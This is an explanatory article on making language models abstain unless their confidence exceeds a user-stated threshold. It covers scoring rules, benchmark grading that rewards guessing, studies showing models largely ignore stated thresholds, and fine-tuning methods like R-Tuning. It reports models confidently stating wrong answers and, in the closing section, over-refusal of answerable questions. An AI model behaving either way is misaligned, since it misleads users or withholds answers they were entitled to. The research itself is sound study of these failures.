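# Training language models to answer only above a stated confidence threshold

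## What the instruction asks of a model

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, generate text by predicting it piece by piece. When a question goes beyond what a model learned in training, the model often gives a specific, false answer in the same tone as a true one. Researchers call this a hallucination. One remedy is to let the model abstain, by replying "I don't know" or something equivalent, unless its answer is likely enough to be right. The user sets the required likelihood by writing a threshold, t, into the prompt. If t is 75%, the model should answer only if its chance of being right is higher than 75%. The user can choose t to suit the question, since someone revising for a quiz may accept better-than-even odds, while someone checking the load limit of a lift would presumably want more certainty.

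The standard wording comes from *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025), a preprint from OpenAI and Georgia Tech. They suggested adding to each test question a sentence that begins "Answer only if you are > t confident" and then explains that a correct answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a mistake loses t/(1 − t) points. They drew on large exams such as India's JEE and earlier versions of the American SAT, which have deducted marks for wrong answers and told candidates so in advance, and they wanted language model benchmarks to do the same. Within months, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) turned the sentence into a training prompt in *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning*.

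The prompt states the penalty for a wrong answer because no single penalty suits every use. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) point out in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, the journal article that grew out of the preprint, that OpenAI's published guidelines for its models rank a correct answer above no answer and no answer above a wrong one, but attach no figures. A model that isn't told the penalty has to use one trade-off between answering more questions and making fewer errors, so no model will be best for everyone. Stating the penalty in the prompt could in principle let one model serve all users. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues acknowledge that real users rarely state a threshold, so for now researchers use the instruction more than the public does.

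### The answering rule

Let q be the model's true chance of being right on a question. This sounds odd for a question with one right answer, but there is a plain reading: have the model answer the question many times, and q is the share of correct answers. (If it gives the same answer every time, take the share over many questions that look alike to it.) Let λ be the error penalty, the points lost for a wrong answer. An answer then has an expected score of

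q − λ(1 − q),

while abstaining scores 0 for certain. Now put in the penalty from the instruction, λ = t/(1 − t):

q − (1 − q) · t/(1 − t) = [q(1 − t) − t(1 − q)]/(1 − t) = (q − t)/(1 − t).

The denominator is positive for any t below 1, so the sign depends only on q − t. Answering is better than abstaining when q is above t, worse when q is below t, and equally good when q equals t.

The algebra also runs the other way. For any penalty λ, answering pays when q exceeds λ/(1 + λ), so each penalty has a threshold hidden in it and each threshold a penalty:

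t = λ/(1 + λ) and λ = t/(1 − t).

Take one question on which the model has a 60% chance of being right.

| Stated threshold t | Error penalty λ | Expected score of answering at q = 0.6 | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.6 | Answer |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2 | Answer |
| 0.75 | 3 | 0.6 − 1.2 = −0.6 | Abstain |
| 0.9 | 9 | 0.6 − 3.6 = −3.0 | Abstain |

The penalty for a wrong answer changes from the first row to the last, but the model's knowledge stays the same. The penalty is 99 points at t = 0.99 and grows without limit as t approaches 1.

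The 2025 preprint mistakenly gives a penalty of 2 for t = 0.75. The formula on the same page gives 3, and Kalai and colleagues use 3 in the journal article. A penalty of 2 corresponds to a threshold of two thirds. The journal article mostly uses another marking scheme, which awards t points for abstaining and none for a mistake, and leads to the same answering rule.

### Why right-or-wrong grading favours a guess

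Ordinary grading is the case t = 0, where a correct answer earns 1 point and a wrong answer or "I don't know" earns 0. The expected score is q for answering and 0 for abstaining, so guessing is better whenever q is above 0. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), a summary of the preprint for general readers, gives the example of a model that knows nothing about a person and guesses that their birthday is September 10. The guess has a 1 in 365 chance of earning the point, while a model that says "I don't know" is certain to score 0.

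Kalai and colleagues prove a slightly more general version, in which the test-taker is unsure which answers the grader will accept and may hold any beliefs about them. Some answer must be correct, so at least one plausible answer has a positive probability of earning the point, and therefore a higher expected score than abstaining. The short proof makes no assumption about how the model works. The result also holds for a model with a search engine, because the marking scheme still rewards a guess when the search finds no answer.

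The same holds when right-or-wrong grading is used for training. Wu and colleagues describe the usual training reward as +1 for a correct response and −1 for an incorrect one. If "I don't know" counts as incorrect, it earns −1, while a guess with probability q of being correct earns 2q − 1 on average. Guessing therefore earns 2q more on average, however unlikely the guess is to be correct.

Kalai and colleagues found that nine of ten widely used benchmarks mark answers only as right or wrong and give no credit for abstaining. The exception was WildBench, in which a language model grades replies to real user chats on a ten-point scale. Even there, under the marking guide, "I don't know" may score lower than a reply that counts as fair despite factual errors.

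Such grading can reverse the ranking of two models. Kalai and colleagues ran two OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions, with no penalty in the prompt. GPT-5-mini answered 16.0% correctly, got 20.8% wrong and abstained on 63.2%. The older o4-mini answered 20.6% correctly, got 76.8% wrong and abstained on 2.6%. On accuracy alone, o4-mini ranks higher, despite making more than three times as many mistakes. If each mistake loses one point, as at t = 0.5, GPT-5-mini ranks higher, with −4.8 points per hundred questions to o4-mini's −56.2. Abstaining on every question would score zero, which is better than either model's score.

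### Estimating, comparing and acting

The instruction asks for what Kalai and colleagues call behavioral calibration, which means that at every stated threshold t, the model answers the questions on which its chance q of being right is above t and abstains on the rest. The model doesn't have to state a probability, and an examiner can check its behaviour by asking the same questions at several thresholds and counting right and wrong answers. To behave this way, the model must estimate q, compare the estimate with t, and act on the result. It can fail at any one of these steps while doing the others correctly.

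Estimating q is a different skill from answering correctly, and more knowledge can make it harder. OpenAI gives the example of a question in Māori. A small model with no Māori can safely answer "I don't know", but a model with some Māori has to estimate whether it has enough to answer that particular question.

The model must compare its confidence q with the threshold t stated in the prompt, so changing t should change when it answers. Suppose a model estimates q perfectly but answers exactly when q is above 0.6, whatever t is. It behaves correctly at t = 0.6, but it answers far too often at t = 0.9 and far too rarely at t = 0.2. A test at a single threshold can't show that the model ignores t.

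The model then has to withhold the answer if its confidence is below the threshold. Language models learn from a great deal of text in which questions get answers, and they can still tend to answer when their confidence is low. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3, an open-source model, for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to respond only if it knew. On three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January (written as 03-07, 15-06 and 01-01). The real date is in autumn. The three different answers are good evidence that the model's chance of being right was low. The replies alone don't show whether it never formed a usable estimate or formed one and answered anyway.

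Because the three jobs are separate, a developer can train the model only to make the estimate and write it down as a number, leaving the comparison and the decision to a simple rule outside the model. Training on the instruction itself is more ambitious, because the model must do all three jobs and the only visible result is an answer or an abstention.

### Counting the errors

Take 100 questions and a model that gets 60 of them right when it must answer every one. That 60% is its forced accuracy. Now let it abstain. Three measures describe what it does:

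- Coverage is the share of all questions that the model answers.
- Accuracy among answered questions is the number of correct answers divided by the number of answers given.
- The overall error rate is the number of wrong answers divided by all 100 questions, abstentions included.

Here are four ways the same model could behave and the points each would earn at t = 0.75, where a mistake loses 3 points.

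| Behaviour | Right | Wrong | Abstained | Coverage | Accuracy among answered questions | Overall error rate | Points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers everything | 60 | 40 | 0 | 100% | 60% | 40% | −60 |
| Abstains on a random half | 30 | 20 | 50 | 50% | 60% | 20% | −30 |
| Abstains on the more doubtful half | 42 | 8 | 50 | 50% | 84% | 8% | 18 |
| Answers only 20, moderately well chosen | 15 | 5 | 80 | 20% | 75% | 5% | 0 |

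A model that abstains at random on half of all questions halves its overall error rate, but the answers it still gives are no more likely to be correct than before. A paper that reports only a lower overall error rate therefore hasn't shown that its model can tell good answers from bad ones.

The problem is worse in the last two rows, where the two error rates move in opposite directions. The model that answers only 20 questions has a lower overall error rate than the one that withholds its doubtful half (5% against 8%), but a larger share of the answers it gives are wrong (25% against 16%). Which model is safer depends on whether the user cares about the total number of false statements or about how far to trust a given answer.

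The points combine the two concerns, with t setting their relative weight. By the formula above, the total equals the number of answers times (accuracy among answered questions − t)/(1 − t). The total is positive exactly when that accuracy is above t. The model in the last row scores zero because its accuracy, 75%, equals t.

Papers on this topic define "accuracy" differently. Wu and colleagues divide the number of correct answers by the total number of questions, so they would give the model in the third row an accuracy of 42%. He, He and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets*, divide by the number of questions the model answered and would report 84%.

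### When accuracy reaches the threshold

A user who writes 75% into the prompt will probably expect at least three quarters of the answers to be correct. Under ideal conditions, the rule meets this expectation. If the model answers only questions on which q is above t, then the average of q over those questions, which is the expected accuracy of its answers, is also above t. He et al. make this argument but note that it describes an idealized model and guarantees nothing about a real one. The argument assumes that the model's estimates match its true chances of being correct and that the model follows the rule exactly.

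Suppose a model estimates its chance of being right at 0.8 on each of 100 questions, when the true chance is q = 0.6. At t = 0.75 it answers all of them, gets about 60 right and has a net loss of about 60 points. Following the threshold more closely would not help, because the model already followed it and the error is in its estimates.

Estimates that are too low make a model withhold correct answers. Suppose t is 0.75 and q is 0.9 on each of 100 questions. A model that estimates 0.7 abstains on all of them, and the user loses about 90 correct answers. Accuracy among answered questions doesn't measure this loss, because the model answered none. Wu and colleagues therefore use two tests. Among the questions a model answers, the share it gets right should be above t. Among the questions it abstains on, the share it would have answered correctly at t = 0 should be below t. The overcautious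 model fails the second test, because that share is about 90% and the limit is 75%.

Even with both tests, averages can hide answers that the model should have withheld. Suppose that at t = 0.75 a model answers 60 questions with q = 0.95 and another 20 with q = 0.6. It will get about 69 of the 80 right, or 86%, which is above the threshold. But it should have abstained on the 20, and answering them lowered its expected score by 12 points. Accuracy above t is therefore expected of a compliant model but doesn't prove compliance.

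The rule may also be stricter than the user intended. It sets a minimum for each answer, so the average is normally higher. If q is spread evenly between 0 and 1 over the questions, a perfect model told 75% will answer the quarter of them with the highest q and be right 87.5% of the time. If the user only wanted three in four answers to be correct overall, a threshold of 50% would have achieved that and doubled the number of answers. He and colleagues define success as an accuracy of at least t among answered questions, which is a weaker requirement than the rule their reward encourages. This is reasonable for an evaluation, because nobody can observe q directly for each question, but passing does not prove that the model used the right cutoff.

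### The training methods in brief

Supervised fine-tuning is one of the two main ways developers change how a finished language model behaves. They collect prompts with the replies they want, then adjust the model to make those replies more probable. To teach abstention, they make "I don't know" the desired reply to some questions.

In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own replies, and training makes the higher-scoring ones more probable. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) uses questions whose answers a program can check, such as mathematics problems with a numerical solution. The usual reward depends only on whether the answer is correct. Training for abstention replaces it with a three-way reward, most simply 1 for a correct answer, 0 for an abstention and −λ for a wrong answer.

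Most of the work on stated thresholds uses one RLVR algorithm, group relative policy optimization (GRPO). For each prompt it samples a group of replies, scores them all, subtracts the group's mean reward from each reward and divides by the group's standard deviation:

advantage = (reward − group mean)/(group standard deviation).

Training makes a reply more probable if its advantage is positive and less probable if it is negative, in proportion to the size of the advantage. For example, at λ = 1, which corresponds to t = 0.5, a group of eight replies might contain four correct answers, two abstentions and two wrong answers. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.83, so the correct answers get an advantage of about 0.9, the abstentions −0.3 and the wrong answers −1.5. Abstaining becomes a little less likely, which is appropriate because the model was right in four of the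 six cases in which it answered. If two answers were correct and four wrong, the abstentions would get +0.3, and the model would become more likely to say "I don't know" to that question.

The algorithm was not given q, so it used the hit rate within the group as an estimate. With a three-way reward, an abstention has a positive advantage exactly when that hit rate is below t. Over many questions, the model can learn to recognise, before it answers, the kind of question on which it tends to fail. This fails with a right-or-wrong reward, because an abstention scores the same as a wrong answer. In any group with at least one correct reply, both get the same negative advantage, so training gradually eliminates "I don't know" from the model's replies.

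Dividing the advantage by the standard deviation preserves its sign but can change its size. He et al. attribute the failure of early attempts to train on the instruction largely to this step, which removes much of the difference between stated thresholds.

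## How models respond to a stated threshold without special training

Special training would be unnecessary if ordinary models already followed a stated threshold. Several groups have tested whether they do by putting a scoring rule in an existing model's prompt and counting how often it abstains. Some prompts state only the penalty λ, so the model has to work out the threshold, while others state the threshold t itself.

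### Penalties of up to 100 points

Mohamadi, Wang and Li (2025), in *Honesty over Accuracy*, tested 11 leading models of 2025, including Gemini 2.5 Pro, Kimi-K2 and DeepSeek-Reasoner. The questions came from GSM8K (school maths word problems), MedQA (medical licensing exams) and GPQA (graduate-level science). The researchers told each model the penalty for a wrong answer, allowed it to abstain and asked it to maximise its expected score. The penalties were 1, 5, 25 and 100 points, corresponding to thresholds of 50%, 83%, 96% and 99%. The models typically abstained on less than 1% of questions and got more than 10% wrong, and neither figure changed much as the penalty rose.

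Answering everything isn't necessarily bad behaviour at the lower penalties. A model that does so and gets 90% right earns 0.8 points per question at a penalty of 1 and 0.4 at a penalty of 5. It could do better by withholding its weakest answers, but it still beats a model that always abstains. At a penalty of 25 it loses 1.6 points per question, and at 100 it loses 9.1. The models behaved almost identically at all four penalties, which is the evidence that they failed to respond to the stated threshold.

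Models trained to reason at length before answering did no better, and some were among the least responsive to the penalty. Mohamadi and colleagues concluded that a prompt cannot override training that rewards any answer over no answer, and then trained models with a penalty for mistakes. I-CALM and *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, both described below, show that this conclusion is too strong, because other prompts make models abstain often, though how often they abstain does not track the threshold.

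Some larger models do respond to a stated threshold. Kalai and colleagues stated t itself to four models from the second half of 2025 on the SimpleQA questions, and all four abstained more as t rose. But they still answered too often, and at both t = 0.75 and t = 0.9 they scored less than the 0 they would have got by abstaining on every question. At t = 0.75 their scores ran from −0.05 points per question for Gemini 3 Pro to −0.31 for GPT-5, with Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5 in between. At t = 0.9, where a mistake loses 9 points, the scores ran from −1.01 for Claude Opus 4.5 to −1.50 for Gemini 3 Pro.

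### Decisions and stated confidence

A model that never abstains may be following the rule but overestimating how likely it is to be right. To test this, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (*Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, 2026) asked models for a confidence figure along with each answer. This let them compare each decision with the one the rule required at the model's stated confidence.

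The ten models tested included GPT-5-mini, Gemini 3 Flash, Llama 4 Maverick and DeepSeek-V3.2 with and without extended reasoning. Penalties ranged from 0.1 to 100, and the hardest questions came from Humanity's Last Exam, a benchmark on which most of these models were usually wrong. As the penalty rose, the models' stated confidence and abstention rate changed little. On Humanity's Last Exam at penalties of 10 or more, where t is at least 91%, the decision to answer or abstain matched the rule on between 12% of questions (DeepSeek-V3.2 with extended reasoning) and 62% (Gemini 2.5 Flash). Even the higher rate is weak evidence of good decisions, because the models answered nearly every question, so a high match rate mostly reflects very high stated confidence.

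Many of the model's answers had a stated confidence below the threshold, so overconfidence explains only part of the behaviour.

Wang and colleagues then withheld every answer whose stated confidence fell below the threshold, instead of letting the models decide when to abstain. To make scores comparable across penalties, they divided the points per question by 1 + λ, so a model that answers everything scores its accuracy minus t. All ten models improved in the high-penalty tests on Humanity's Last Exam. GPT-5-nano went from −0.69 to −0.004 and Gemini 2.5 Flash from −0.78 to −0.46. The stated confidence evidently contained information that the models had not used when deciding whether to answer.

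Still, none of the ten models scored as high as zero, the score for always abstaining. Gemini 2.5 Flash gained less than most because its confidence estimates were poor. They averaged 85%, and the average gap between confidence and accuracy was 73 percentage points. On a test this hard, much of the gain comes from answering fewer questions. GPT-5-nano stated the lowest confidence of the ten, 51% on average, so the outside rule could withhold most of its answers.

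The prompt may have worsened the results. It didn't include the threshold, so a model had to work out that a penalty of 10 implies a threshold of 91%. It also included a request for "your best answer" right after the option to abstain, which a model could reasonably take as an instruction to answer. Wang and colleagues tried a second version that told the model to use its confidence in deciding and to abstain if it wasn't confident enough, but behaviour hardly changed. They also acknowledge that the confidence a model states may differ from whatever internal estimate its decisions depend on.

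### The bet without the question

An older experiment suggests that models can do the arithmetic of gains and losses when that is their only task. In *Answer, Refuse, or Guess?*, Wu, Tam and colleagues (2025) tested six models from 2024: GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Pro and a smaller model from each of the three companies. The questions were multiple-choice with four options, and the prompt stated the points for a correct answer, a wrong answer and a refusal.

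In the most extreme setting, a correct answer and a refusal both scored 0 and a wrong answer lost a point, so answering could never score higher than refusing. Yet the models refused only 6% to 42% of the time on GPQA. The researchers then replaced the science questions with a game of pure chance, such as picking one of four boxes, under the same scoring rule. Across 100 different wordings of the game, the same models refused 93% to 99% of the time.

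So the models could identify the bet as a bad one, but mostly failed to act on this when they also had to solve a science problem. Wu, Tam and colleagues therefore split the work into three separate prompts: answer the question, estimate the confidence, then decide whether to submit the answer. On GPQA, with 1 point for a correct answer and a loss of 8 for a wrong one, which implies a threshold of 89%, this raised the six models' average score from −3.47 to −1.31 points per question. Listing the same three steps in a single prompt raised it only to −3.43.

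Even with the separate prompts, the models scored lower than they would have by refusing every question. The prompts also lowered the average score when the penalty for mistakes was small, because the models then refused questions that were worth a guess. In one sample reply, a model with a stated confidence of 95% reasoned that a possible loss of 8 points outweighed a gain of 1, although answering at that confidence is worth 0.55 points on average. These models are two years old and their scores are mainly of historical interest, but the contrast between the gamble and the question also appears in newer models.

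### A reward for saying "I don't know"

The tests so far, apart from the one by Kalai and colleagues, gave 0 points for abstaining and increased the penalty for mistakes. Zong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *I-CALM*, also varied the reward for abstaining. I-CALM changes only the prompt, adding a request for a confidence figure, a list of payoffs and five principles about truthfulness and responsibility. After each abstention, the researchers made the model guess anyway, so they knew which withheld answers would have been correct.

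A reward for abstaining raises the threshold. If a correct answer earns α points, a wrong one loses β and an abstention earns γ, answering pays when qα − (1 − q)β is greater than γ, which means when

q > (β + γ)/(α + β).

The usual I-CALM payoffs are α = 1, β = 1 and γ = 0.4, so the implied threshold is 70%. In a separate test, the researchers multiplied the payoffs by 100, one at a time. The table gives the results for GPT-5 mini on PopQA, a set of questions about both famous and obscure subjects, with thresholds calculated from the formula.

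| Correct | Wrong | Abstain | Implied threshold | Would-be mistakes withheld | Would-be correct answers given |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | −1 | +0.4 | 70% | 48% | 90% |
| +100 | −1 | +0.4 | 1.4% | 40% | 94% |
| +1 | −100 | +0.4 | 99.4% | 47% | 91% |
| +1 | −1 | +40 | Never answer | 78% | 68% |

A model that weighed expected gains would behave almost the same way in the last two rows. With a penalty of 100 it should answer only when it is almost certain, and with a reward of 40 for abstaining it should never answer. Yet the penalty changed almost nothing, while the reward made GPT-5 mini withhold many more answers, both wrong and right. The model seems to have reacted to the offer of a large reward without working out what the payoffs implied, since it still gave about two thirds of its correct answers when each one earned 39 points less than abstaining would have.

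Zong and colleagues also told models to reply "I don't know" when uncertain, without assigning points to answers. Coverage on PopQA fell from 97% to 29% for GPT-5 mini, from nearly 100% to 70% for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, and from 96% to 0.2% for Llama 3 8B. A prompt can therefore overcome a model's habit of answering, but the size of the effect is hard to control, since the same instruction affected the three models so differently.

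### Mentioning abstention and changing the number

A rule that states a threshold both permits the model to abstain and sets how sure it must be to answer. If the model abstains more often when the rule is added, either could be the cause. Moon (2026) varied them separately in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*.

The main tests used four small open models: OLMo 3 7B, OLMo 2 7B, Tulu 3 8B and SmolLM3 3B. Moon took three published versions of each, from different stages of training, for 12 in all. Eight other open models with up to 32 billion parameters served as a looser check. In the central experiment, every model answered the same 500 short factual questions, half from PopQA and half from TriviaQA.

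The prompt used the wording of the journal article by Kalai and colleagues. For example, "Abstain if probability of being correct is < 75%" was followed by a sentence that gives an abstention 75% of the credit for a correct answer. Moon set the threshold at 50%, 75% or 90%, or left the rule out. A second version of each prompt added the line "Reply with only your answer, or with 'I abstain'." The table gives the percentage of questions on which the models abstained.

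| Model | No rule | t = 50% | t = 75% | t = 90% | Added line, no rule | Added line, t = 50% | Added line, t = 75% | Added line, t = 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean of the 12 main versions | 4 | 24 | 20 | 19 | 54 | 93 | 91 | 92 |
| OLMo 3 7B, final version | 12 | 80 | 70 | 68 | 58 | 97 | 97 | 98 |
| Tulu 3 8B, final version | 2 | 8 | 4 | 3 | 23 | 82 | 76 | 78 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 10 | 53 | 54 | 59 | 53 | 88 | 89 | 92 |
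| Qwen3-14B | 7 | 19 | 17 | 19 | 42 | 63 | 66 | 66 |
| Phi-4 (14B) | 6 | 17 | 16 | 14 | 18 | 38 | 40 | 41 |

At t = 75%, the added line raised average abstention in the main group from 20% to 91%. Raising the threshold from 50% to 90% lowered average abstention by 0.8 percentage points with the line and by 5.5 points without it. Testing the prompt with the line at only one threshold would not have shown that abstention failed to rise with the threshold.

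Average abstention with the line was already 93% at t = 50%, so it had little room to rise. That can't be the whole explanation, because Qwen3-14B and Phi-4 had plenty of room and rose by only about 3 points. The models may also have been obeying the threshold but with very low estimates of their chance of being right. A model that puts this chance below 50% on nearly every question should abstain on nearly all of them at all three thresholds. Moon accepts that the flat rates with the line are largely consistent with this, but the estimates would have to be far too low. An outside rule using a corrected confidence score from the same models could answer 46% of the questions at t = 50% and get 71% of those right, while the models themselves answered 7%.

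Without the line, some decisions fit no set of estimates. Abstaining at t = 50% implies an estimate of q no higher than 50%, so a model that abstains there can't consistently answer the same question at t = 90%. Across five thresholds, the 12 versions made contradictory decisions on an average of 13.5% of questions, and one OLMo 3 version did so on 40%. The average depends on how one counts abstentions, because many replies avoided answering without openly declining. When Moon counted only open refusals, the contradictions stayed common in OLMo 3 and almost disappeared in the other three families. The experiment also can't rule out that changing the threshold in the prompt changes the model's estimate of q.

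The wording around the threshold affected abstention more than the threshold's value did. With t fixed at 75% and no added line, three rephrasings of the rule gave average abstention rates of 10%, 24% and 35%. Telling the model to say "I don't know" if it didn't know the answer, without stating a threshold, gave 55%. Asking for a reply of a few words gave 9%, so restricting the form of the reply doesn't by itself produce abstention. Abstention more likely comes from naming it as a permitted reply.

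Moon next supplied the probability that an answer was correct, so the model didn't have to estimate it. The model saw a question, its own earlier answer and a statement such as "The probability that the candidate answer is correct is 70%", and had to choose between giving the answer and abstaining under a stated threshold. On a scale from 0 (ignoring the threshold) to 1 (following it exactly), the 12 versions averaged 0.037. In Moon's example, a model that placed its thresholds correctly but switched gradually from abstaining to answering would score about 0.22, still well above that average. Tulu 3 and SmolLM3 gave their own assessment of the answer about as much weight as the supplied probability, so the test is a less direct measure of how well they follow a threshold.

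When Moon removed the question and answer and left only the quiz bet, the average rose to 0.18, and one version of Tulu 3 reached 0.51. Wu, Tam and colleagues found the same pattern with their gamble. Qwen3-14B did respond to the threshold when shown a real answer, scoring 0.46, but it hardly changed its behaviour when it had to judge its own answers, as the table shows.

The models chose sensibly which questions to answer. With the added line, they answered only 7% to 9% of questions, and 81% to 84% of those answers were correct, compared with 47% when they had to answer every question. The line made the models more selective, but their cutoff stayed about the same when t changed.

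A good score doesn't prove that a model follows the stated threshold either. All 12 main versions scored below zero at t = 75% without the line. OLMo 2 32B, one of the larger models, earned 0.33 points per question, but its abstention rate went from 40% to 36% to 37% as the threshold rose. Its balance of answers and abstentions happened to be reasonable for t = 75%.

These small models answered short factual questions. The four final versions in the main group differ from the larger models that Kalai and colleagues tested. On a related set of questions, none of them abstained detectably more at t = 90% than at t = 75%. A flat abstention rate in a 7-billion-parameter model is weak evidence about the strongest systems of late 2026, and even the newest model named in these studies, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, dates from March 2026.

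### Confidence without a movable cutoff

Another study seems at first to point the other way. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (*Nature Machine Intelligence*, 2026), Kumaran, Daw and colleagues argue that models do base abstention on an internal sense of confidence. In the first of the experiment's four phases, models chose among four options and could not abstain, which gave a measure of confidence that the option of abstaining could not affect. The models then saw the same questions with an abstention option and an instruction to use it when no answer was clearly correct. The confidence measured in the first phase predicted when they abstained.

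In the third phase, the researchers used activation steering, which alters a model's internal activity while it runs, to test whether changing the model's confidence would change its decision about whether to answer. It did in the one model they steered. This is stronger evidence than a correlation, since a question's difficulty could lower both confidence and willingness to answer without one causing the other.

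In the fourth phase, the prompt stated a threshold and told the model to choose an answer, rate its confidence and give the answer only if the rating was above the threshold. Large models abstained more as the threshold rose, but they didn't keep to it. In Moon's summary of the results, GPT-4o abstained on 47% of questions at a threshold of 10%. With four options, the model's top choice must have an estimated probability of at least 25%, so it should never have abstained at that threshold.

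These findings fit together if a model answers when its confidence exceeds a cutoff of its own, which the prompt can shift but not set. Steering the model's confidence across that cutoff would then change whether it answers. Listing abstention as a possible reply moves the cutoff a long way, while the stated threshold moves it a little in some large models and hardly at all in small ones. This would also explain how the few answers that Moon's models gave could be well chosen at every threshold, even though the number of answers stayed the same.

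Of the three abilities the instruction requires, comparing confidence with the stated threshold seems the most clearly missing. Models can withhold an answer, since one added line gets them to do so on nine questions in ten. They can also make the comparison when it is posed as an abstract bet, but they don't habitually apply it to their own answers. Their estimates of q are informative but often much too high, as the results on Humanity's Last Exam show, and better comparison alone would not correct them.

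More frequent abstention is an easy test for a trained model to pass, because a sentence in the prompt can produce it without special training. A harder test is whether, as the stated threshold t rises, the model answers fewer of the same questions, drops the answers most likely to be wrong, and never answers a question it declined at a lower threshold.

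## Supervised fine-tuning on "I don't know" answers

Prompting gives developers only loose control over when a model abstains. Supervised fine-tuning changes the model itself, but the developer first has to decide which questions should get the reply "I don't know". The right choice depends on the model, because a large model may easily answer a question that a small one can't, and training the large model to decline it would lose a correct answer.

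Zhang, Diao and colleagues (2023), in *R-Tuning*, therefore used the model's own mistakes to choose the questions. Much later work follows the same steps:

1. The model answers every question in a training set.
2. A program compares each answer with the reference answer and marks it right or wrong.
3. The developer keeps the correct answer as the training reply wherever the model was right, and replaces or qualifies it wherever the model was wrong.
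4. The developer fine-tunes the original model on all the resulting pairs.

Zhang and colleagues tried two versions of step 3. In their main version, every training reply contains the correct answer, then the question "Are you sure you accurately answered the question based on your internal knowledge?", then "I am sure" or "I am unsure". A model trained this way still answers every question but flags uncertain answers. The other version replaces the answer to each question the model missed with one of 16 refusals, such as "It is impossible to know". This version trains the model to abstain, so it is closer to answering only above a stated threshold.

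The table shows the replacement version's results with three early open models. ParaRel has short factual questions, and MMLU has multiple-choice exam questions. The last two columns give forced accuracy for the original model and for the same model after ordinary fine-tuning on correct answers only.

| Questions | Model | Coverage | Accuracy among answered questions | Original model | Ordinary fine-tuning |
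|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ParaRel | OpenLLaMA 3B | 45% | 83% | 36% | 61% |
| ParaRel | LLaMA 7B | 44% | 86% | 38% | 64% |
| ParaRel | LLaMA 13B | 44% | 87% | 42% | 67% |
| MMLU | OpenLLaMA 3B | 6% | 22% | 21% | 21% |
| MMLU | LLaMA 7B | 10% | 46% | 27% | 33% |
| MMLU | LLaMA 13B | 43% | 57% | 41% | 43% |

On ParaRel, the models learned which questions to decline. The smallest model learned nothing useful on MMLU, where it declined 94% of questions and did no better than chance on the rest.

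The gain on ParaRel also depends on how heavily mistakes are penalized. Out of 100 questions, the 13B model trained to abstain gives about 38 right answers and 6 wrong ones, compared with 67 right and 33 wrong after ordinary fine-tuning. If a right answer earns 1 point and a mistake loses 1, which corresponds to a 50% confidence threshold, both models score about 33. If a mistake loses 3 points, which corresponds to a 75% threshold, the abstaining model scores 21 and the other scores −34.

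For the main version, Zhang and colleagues ranked the answers by confidence and computed average precision, which is high when correct answers rank above wrong ones. The 13B model scored 68.9 on MMLU, against 51.9 after ordinary fine-tuning. The 7B model gained less than a point, and on ParaRel both models gained half a point or less. Zhang and colleagues also tested questions with no answer. On the set about invented things, such as the lifespan of an invented animal, their models expressed doubt at least 96% of the time. Doubt is the right response to these questions at any threshold, so the result doesn't show how confident a model must be before it answers a question it might get right.

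### The threshold in the labels

R-Tuning sets no explicit threshold, but its labels imply one. Suppose a model has a 60% chance of being right on each of 100 similar questions, and its single answer to each is a random draw. About 60 questions get the label "sure" and 40 get "unsure". Fine-tuning pushes the model's reply probabilities towards these proportions, so "sure" becomes the more probable reply. The same happens whenever the model's chance of being right is above 50%, so the implied threshold in this ideal case is 50%.

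The mix of examples can move it. If each "unsure" example counts λ times, the odds of "sure" against "unsure" become q to λ(1 − q), and "sure" is more probable when

q > λ/(1 + λ).

This is the same formula that links the error penalty to the threshold. Including every "unsure" example three times raises the hidden threshold to 75%. A developer who picks a ratio of answers to refusals for convenience therefore also sets a threshold, perhaps unintentionally.

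Later methods make the cutoff explicit by sampling several answers to each question. In *Utilize the Flow before Stepping into the Same River Twice*, Zhu, Ma and colleagues (2024) sampled ten answers to each open-ended question and calculated the share that were correct. If that share fell below a cutoff, they changed the training reply to "I don't know". Here is how the labels would change if the developer set the cutoff to match different thresholds.

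| Correct answers in 10 samples | Label at t = 0.5 | Label at t = 0.75 | Label at t = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Answer | Answer | Answer |
| 8 | Answer | Answer | "I don't know" |
| 6 | Answer | "I don't know" | "I don't know" |
| 3 | "I don't know" | "I don't know" | "I don't know" |

For the question that the model gets right in 6 of 10 samples, the estimate of q is 0.6, which is above t = 0.5 but below t = 0.75. A dataset built with the lower threshold therefore trains the model to answer, while one built with the higher threshold trains it to abstain, even though the model's knowledge is the same. The user can't reverse this after training by writing a different threshold in the prompt, because the target responses in training never depended on that number.

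With only ten samples, chance can also mislabel a question. A question with q = 0.6 has about a 17% chance of yielding eight or more correct answers, which would mislabel it at t = 0.75, and about the same chance of yielding four or fewer, which would mislabel it at t = 0.5.

In another variant, Zhang and colleagues sampled ten answers per question, without checking whether they were correct, and labelled a question "unsure" if its answers were among the most varied half. The cutoff therefore depends on the dataset. If a model knew the answers to 90% of the questions, the procedure would still label half of the questions "unsure", and the model would know the answers to at least 80% of those.

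### Over-refusal

Models trained this way often abstain on questions they could have answered. Zhu and colleagues call this over-refusal. They cite an earlier experiment in which refusal training cut the share of questions answered correctly from 45% to 29% on TriviaQA and from 25% to 16% on Natural Questions, two sets of factual questions.

Those figures include correct answers that a model obeying a threshold would also have withheld. Abstaining is a mistake only on questions where q is above t.

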